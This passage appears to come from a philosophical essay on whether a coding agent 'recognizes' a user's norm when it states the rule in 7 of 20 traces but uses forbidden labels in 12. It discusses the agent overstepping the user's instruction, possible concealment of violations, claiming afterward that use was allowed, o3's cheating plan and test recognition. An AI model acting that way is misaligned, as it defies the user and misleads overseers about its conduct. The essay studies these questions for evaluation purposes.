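| Event | The agent recognized the norm | It did not, or at least not in writing |
| Standing belief | The agent's belief came to the surface | The agent had the same belief, but it stayed below the surface |
| Disposition to believe | The agent formed the belief | It would have formed the belief if prompted |
| In-between belief | The agent showed one of the signs of believing | It lacked that sign but may have shown others |
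| Characters | The model played a character that recognized the norm | It played one that did not, or that kept quiet about it |

### A rate is not a degree of belief

The 35% figure does not necessarily measure how strongly the agent believed the labels were forbidden. Philosophers do measure belief on a scale from 0 to 1. A common approach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equates a person's degree of belief with the most they would (or should) pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that it is open.

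The statement rate is the share of traces that the judge counts as stating the norm, so it can differ from the probability an agent states. If an agent writes "70% likely to be forbidden" in every trace, its stated probability is 70%, but its statement rate is 100% if the judge accepts hedged statements and 0% otherwise. If another agent writes "definitely forbidden" in 7 of 20 traces and never raises the subject in the others, its statement rate is 35%, although it expresses complete certainty whenever it mentions the norm.

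The traces without a statement are the main problem for the shortcut. If the coding agent believed to degree 0.35 that the labels are forbidden, it would believe to degree 0.65 that they are allowed, but the lack of a statement in its other 13 traces isn't evidence of doubt.

Offering the agent a 50-cent bet that pays $1 if the user ruled out the labels would show the difference. An agent with a steady degree of belief of 0.35 should decline in every run. An agent that would be certain as soon as it considered the question should accept in every run, even if it usually doesn't mention the norm.

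Even knowing how confident the agent is that the labels are forbidden might still not settle whether it believes they are. A person with a ticket in a fair lottery may be 99.99% confident of losing and still regard the result as an open question. The same person may simply believe that their son is at school, while being less than 99.99% confident that he is.

### Recognition as an event in one run

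Philosophers call a belief occurrent when it is at the front of someone's mind and dispositional, or standing, when it is not. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry believes plaid ties are hideous but rarely thinks about it, so the belief is only occasionally occurrent.

The event reading counts only occurrent recognition. On this reading, the agent recognized the norm in seven runs, and asking whether it recognized the norm in general is like asking whether a coin tossed 20 times landed heads. This reading fits how the runs work, because the agent in the fourth run can't see the trace from the third. It also suits an investigator who wants to explain the damage done in one run, and so needs to know what happened in that run.

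Recognizing a norm need not produce a sentence about it in the trace. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (2018) notes that philosophers use "occurrent" in more than one sense. Some mean that a belief is conscious, while others mean only that it is active, which includes beliefs that guide an action or contribute to unconscious reasoning. If active recognition counts, the model may have recognized the norm in some of the 13 runs that don't mention it, as well as in the seven that do, but the traces don't show which ones.

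A defender of the event reading can accept this and treat seven as a minimum, assuming each statement reflects recognition and doesn't just echo the user's words. Identifying the other cases would then require evidence from outside the trace, such as a probe applied just before the agent opens the file.

People often use "recognize" for a momentary event. A person can recognize a face in an instant and go on believing for years that it was their neighbor's. So it may not matter much here whether a passing thought can be a belief. Some philosophers would say it can't, because believing something consists of having certain dispositions and the thought is only a sign of them.

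The event reading would gain support if the 20 runs fell into two distinct groups. If a probe found the difference between "forbidden" and "permitted" in only some of the runs, and the agent left the labels alone in most of those and used them in nearly all the others, recognition would look like something that happened in some runs and not in others. If the probe gave similar results in every run, the statement would look more like an occasional expression of something common to all the runs.

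### Recognition as a standing belief

Someone who can run a six-minute mile still has that ability while asleep. Likewise, Harry still believes that plaid ties are hideous while he thinks about lunch. On this reading, the coding agent believed that the labels were off limits in all 20 runs, and the statement rate shows only how readily the belief came up.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories of belief it examines allow agents built on language models to have beliefs. One of these theories, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. This definition doesn't require the believer to mention the belief or to have any conscious experience.

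Some experimental evidence also supports this. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single hidden number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it could predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs. For the coding agent, a researcher could estimate such a number from its answers to some questions about the labels and test how well the number predicts its answers to others.

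The weights contain no information about this user's folder, so the model could hold a standing belief of this kind only while the instruction remains in the context. "The model believes the labels are off limits" is therefore shorthand for a claim about the model together with its input in this conversation.

The agent's 12 violations don't refute the standing-belief reading, because people with the same belief act differently if they want different things. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. The agent may have believed that the labels were forbidden but given more weight to a high score. This makes the reading hard to test, because one interpreter could say the agent knew the rule fully but cared little about rules, while another could say it didn't know the rule and was very eager to finish the job. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, two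 philosophers who define belief through interpretation, accept that incompatible interpretations can sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

New conditions can separate some interpretations. A researcher could tell the agent that it will lose points for breaking any instruction, without saying which instructions matter. An agent that knew about the rule but didn't care should then avoid the labels. But the warning might also prompt an agent that had overlooked the rule to reread the user's message, so a change in behavior would fit both interpretations.

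More seriously, the belief often failed to surface when it was most relevant. In eight runs, the agent used the forbidden labels without mentioning the instruction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a believer as typically disposed to treat the content of a belief as true whenever it matters to their reasoning. Harry can cook dinner without thinking about plaid ties, but if he cheerfully bought one, his friends would wonder whether he really disliked them.

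The usual defense is that a disposition appears in behavior only when nothing interferes. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the interfering factors excusing conditions. A skater who knows the ice is thin may fail to warn others because the sun is in his eyes, and that is no reason to doubt that he knows. But Schwitzgebel adds that such excuses must have limits, or they could be used to defend any claim about what someone believes. A defender of the standing-belief reading should therefore specify the excuse and test it. For example, if the agent left out the norm because its traces were short, longer traces should include it more often.

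### A disposition to form the belief

Someone who could glance at the house across the street and count six windows may never have formed a belief about how many it has. They are disposed to believe that it has six, which is different from already believing it but not thinking about it at the moment. Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" draws this distinction.

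The coding agent might be in a similar position. The user's message rules out using the labels, the folder listing shows which file contains them, and the agent plans to load that file. The agent has to combine these facts to conclude that its plan breaks the instruction. The inference is simple, but an agent busy with data formats might not make it. On this reading, the agent made the inference in seven runs and could have made it in the others but didn't.

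Follow-up questions can't easily distinguish this reading from a standing belief, because both predict the answers o3 gave METR about its cheating plan. The model may have believed all along that the plan went against the user's intention, or it may have worked this out only when asked.

It is also unclear where a disposition ends and a belief begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people seem to believe that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, fewer than eleven and so on, without storing each fact separately. Dennett suggests that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. By this standard, the coding agent probably believed that its plan was forbidden in every one of the 20 runs, and the two readings become the same. But swiftness is a matter of degree, so the standard gives no sharp boundary.

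A defender of the distinction between a standing belief and a disposition to believe can look at the agent's conduct instead of its speed. A standing belief should influence what the agent does without prompting, whereas a mere ability to form the belief should not. In the 13 runs where the user's instruction about the labels was present but the trace never mentioned it, the agent used the labels 8 times (62%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 36% to 82%). If the agent used them in 90% of runs with the instruction deleted, the difference would suggest that the instruction restrained it in some of those 13 runs, which would favor a standing belief. If it had used the labels in 12 of the 13, the disposition-to-believe reading would be more plausible.

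Selection could explain part of that gap. An agent that never considers using the labels has little reason to mention that they are forbidden. If this happened in 2 of the 20 runs, both silent, the agent would have used the labels in only 11 of the 13 silent runs (85%) if the unstated norm had no effect. The observed 62% would then be weaker evidence that the norm had an effect.

The type-hint models that Montoya and colleagues studied show that unstated recognition can influence behavior, although those models were recognizing tests, not norms.

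### Neither believing nor failing to believe

Schwitzgebel describes a driver, Ben, who reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realizes at once that he will need another route. The next morning he drives toward the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees it, and makes the same mistake the day after. He also forgets to leave early and fails to notice that his new route would take him past the dry cleaners.

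If asked, Ben would say the bridge is closed, but he often acts as if it were open. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case, where it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. The coding agent may be in a similar state if it gives the right answer when asked but mentions the norm in only 35% of its runs and uses the labels in 60%.

Schwitzgebel argues that believing something involves a cluster of dispositions. A person who believes the ice is thin will tend to say so, skate carefully and warn others, among other things. Someone can have only some of these tendencies, and there is no clear point at which they have enough to count as believing it. He compares this to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. It is stable enough for his son to play games on a plane, but not for a friend who needs to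 print her dissertation. The most accurate way to describe the computer is to say when it is likely to crash, without using the word "stable". An accurate description of the coding agent would likewise include how often it stated the norm, how it answered questions and how it acted, but not whether it recognized the norm.

This reading fits some accounts of belief better than others. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* includes conscious feelings among the relevant dispositions. If a language model has no conscious experience, it would lack those feelings even if it stated the norm in every run and always obeyed it, so it would be at most an in-between case of belief. Stalnaker's definition does not have this consequence.

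In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) reject Schwitzgebel's theory of belief and deny that it has a real advantage in explaining in-between cases. But the in-between reading doesn't depend on his theory. Schwitzgebel points out that someone who thinks of beliefs as internal representations can also allow for partial cases, since a representation may play only part of the role that belief requires.

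Another critic, Rowbottom (2007), suggests in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief* that an in-between state might just be an ordinary degree of belief that is very sensitive to context. Rowbottom's example is Antonio, who feels sure in some situations that God exists and equally sure in others that God does not. Antonio's degree of belief that God exists could be close to 1 against one set of background information and close to 0 against another.

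This suits reasoning models fairly well, because each sampled sentence changes the context for the next one. An agent that has written "I'll load every file in the folder" is working from different text than one that has written "First, let me check the user's restrictions", so its degree of belief could differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder also propose ways to study how beliefs change within a single instance of a model as it reasons, which could help test this.

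Schwitzgebel replies that a shifting degree of belief doesn't describe a person's overall attitude. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but consistently underestimates her Black students. Which view she holds is hard to say while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. The same question arises for the coding agent before it has written its first token. On Rowbottom's account, every partial trace could have a degree of belief, but the model's overall attitude would then be a distribution of those degrees. An in-between account could predict the same runs, so the two accounts would then disagree only about what to call them.

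Rowbottom also imagines a prankster who knows that the ice is thin but doesn't warn anyone because he would enjoy seeing them fall through. He fully believes the ice is thin, even though his behavior is mixed. A coding agent that had learned to hide its violations could show the same mixture of silence and misconduct. Schwitzgebel can agree that the prankster believes, because he would count malice as an excusing condition. To apply that excuse to the agent, a researcher would need separate evidence of concealment, such as a statement rate that drops when the agent is told that someone will read its traces.

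Smolin and Wilder's approach can be used to compare the in-between reading with a single steady belief. We hardly need a more complicated description if one number predicts the agent's statements, answers and conduct reasonably well. But if each has to be measured separately, as in Ben's case, a plain yes or no would leave out too much.

### A source of different characters

The readings so far assume that the runs come from one agent with one set of attitudes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating a language model as a simulator that can play many characters. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, although the characters can appear to have them. On this view, a careful assistant might appear in seven of the coding agent's 20 traces and a hurried programmer in many of the others.

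Shanahan and colleagues explain the idea with a game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it through yes-or-no questions. When the person gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the person regenerates that response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. The researchers say that the possible objects exist in "superposition", a distribution over everything consistent with the conversation so far, and they describe the chatbot's characters in the same way. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns a reduced version of the game into a web application for teaching students how language models work.

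The user's message to the coding agent sets the norm about the forbidden file, whereas nothing in the conversation determines the chatbot's secret object. Every character therefore has access to the same instruction, so a run without the statement is not like a run in which the chatbot has chosen a different object. The characters would have to differ in whether they notice, mention or care about the instruction.

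Reasoning traces also weaken the analogy. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot could easily keep to one object if it recorded its choice in a hidden monologue. A reasoning trace can do this. Once the coding agent has written that the labels are off limits, that sentence stays in its context for the rest of the run. Before that point, though, the run could still continue with or without that conclusion.

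The paper focuses on base models, which have not yet been trained further to become assistants. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how such training affects their framework, and that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down. They still consider role-play a useful way to describe trained models, because taking a model's apparent desires literally remains problematic. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) likewise notes in a footnote that this framing permits humanlike language "with a degree of impunity". But if training has given a model one consistent personality, differences between its runs may need another explanation.

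The characters reading makes a testable prediction. Suppose the user also tells the agent not to delete the raw data, and the agent states each norm in 35% of 200 runs. If the two statements were independent, both would appear in about 25 runs. If the same careful character were responsible for both, they could appear together in as many as 70. A high overlap would favor the characters reading over one in which each statement is a separate chance event. A researcher would have to compare traces of similar length, because longer traces are more likely to mention both norms whatever character the model is playing.

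Shanahan and colleagues also propose using repeated answers to work out why a model has said something false. The answers should vary widely in meaning if the model is making things up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with wrong information. A deceptive character may be just as consistent in one context but change its answer for a different listener. In their example, a dishonest car dealer deceives one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows.

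This could be adapted for a coding agent that claims, after a violation, that the user allowed it to use the labels. If regenerated answers switch between "allowed" and "forbidden", the agent probably has no settled account of what the user allowed. If they all say "allowed", the researcher could ask again in two copies of the conversation, one with a questioner who clearly knows the rule and one with a questioner who seems not to. The agent looks deceptive if it says "allowed" only to the second questioner, but it may have misunderstood the instruction if it says so to both.

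### Four dimensions of stability

"Stable recognition" can refer to several properties, and an agent may have one without the others.

- **Across runs:** two runs on the same input usually agree on whether they state the norm. At a statement rate of 35%, they agree only 54.5% of the time, barely better than two fair coins.
- **Across paraphrases:** the statement rate stays about the same when researchers reword the task or the norm without changing its meaning.
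- **Across follow-up questions:** the agent gives the same answer about its action when the question or the questioner changes, and keeps to it when challenged.
- **In conduct:** the agent consistently follows the norm or consistently breaks it, without switching from run to run.

The four invented agents below all use the labels in 90% of runs when the input doesn't contain the norm. The other figures come from inputs that contain it.

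| Agent | Statement rate with the original wording | Range across five paraphrases | Says when asked that using the labels is forbidden | Uses the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 31% to 38% | 98% | 60% |
| B | 98% | 6% to 98% | 97% | 15% |
| C | 97% | 95% to 99% | 52% | 94% |
| D | 1% | 0% to 2% | 99% | 2% |

Agent A's traces vary a lot from run to run, but its statement rate hardly depends on the wording, and it nearly always answers correctly when asked. Agent B looks very reliable with the original wording, but another phrasing can reduce its statement rate to 6%, which a test using only the original wording would miss.

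Agent C almost always writes that the labels are off limits and then uses them, yet in follow-up answers it acknowledges the rule only about half the time. Agent D hardly ever mentions the norm and nearly always obeys it, so its conduct is as predictable as Agent C's. A standing belief would explain Agent D's conduct well, but someone who counted only statements would conclude that Agent D almost never recognized the norm.

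No average of these columns would be a good overall score. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about people, whose dispositions can differ in so many ways that a single degree of belief or confidence often can't describe them adequately.

Experiments on factual beliefs show that the strength of a model's belief can differ from its stability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how strongly a model supports a statement from how well that support persists across the model's wider set of beliefs. On its scale, the median of the 12 models tested scored 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

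The study then compared beliefs that the models held with the same probability. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more when someone repeatedly challenged them in conversation. A researcher could similarly challenge the coding agent by telling it that the user probably wouldn't mind. Norms may behave differently from facts, though. A model learns a city's location during training, but it learns about the labels from one sentence in its input. A later sentence could actually change what the user permits.

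### Blame and trust

If recognition is an event, criticism for a knowing violation seems to fit only the four runs in which the agent stated the norm and then used the labels. If it is a standing belief, the criticism would also apply to the eight runs in which the agent used the labels without stating the norm. Schwitzgebel argues that people in an in-between state of belief can deserve praise or blame in some respects but not in others. It would be odd to call Ben ignorant of the bridge closure or try to persuade him of it, but his family can still criticize him for driving as though the bridge were open. Juliet deserves credit for how she assessed the evidence on race and intelligence, but not for having deeply egalitarian attitudes.

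Schwitzgebel is writing about people, and Shanahan and colleagues would resist applying such judgments literally to a language model. In their view, a chatbot acts but doesn't act for itself. Blaming the character in a trace would be a little like blaming a character in an improvised play, and the model may not play the same character in the next run.

They don't think this makes the model safe to trust. If a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences, and a user it tricks into sending money is harmed even if it was only playing a part. Trusting a model also means judging how it will behave in future runs, so the judgment has to be about the model and not only the character in one trace.

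That judgment can still depend on the intended use, as it does for Schwitzgebel's computer. Agent A might be acceptable in a system that asks it about the user's restrictions before every file access and blocks the action if the agent's answer is that the file is forbidden. It would be a poor choice for a system that relies on the agent to raise the problem unprompted, since it does so in only about a third of its runs.
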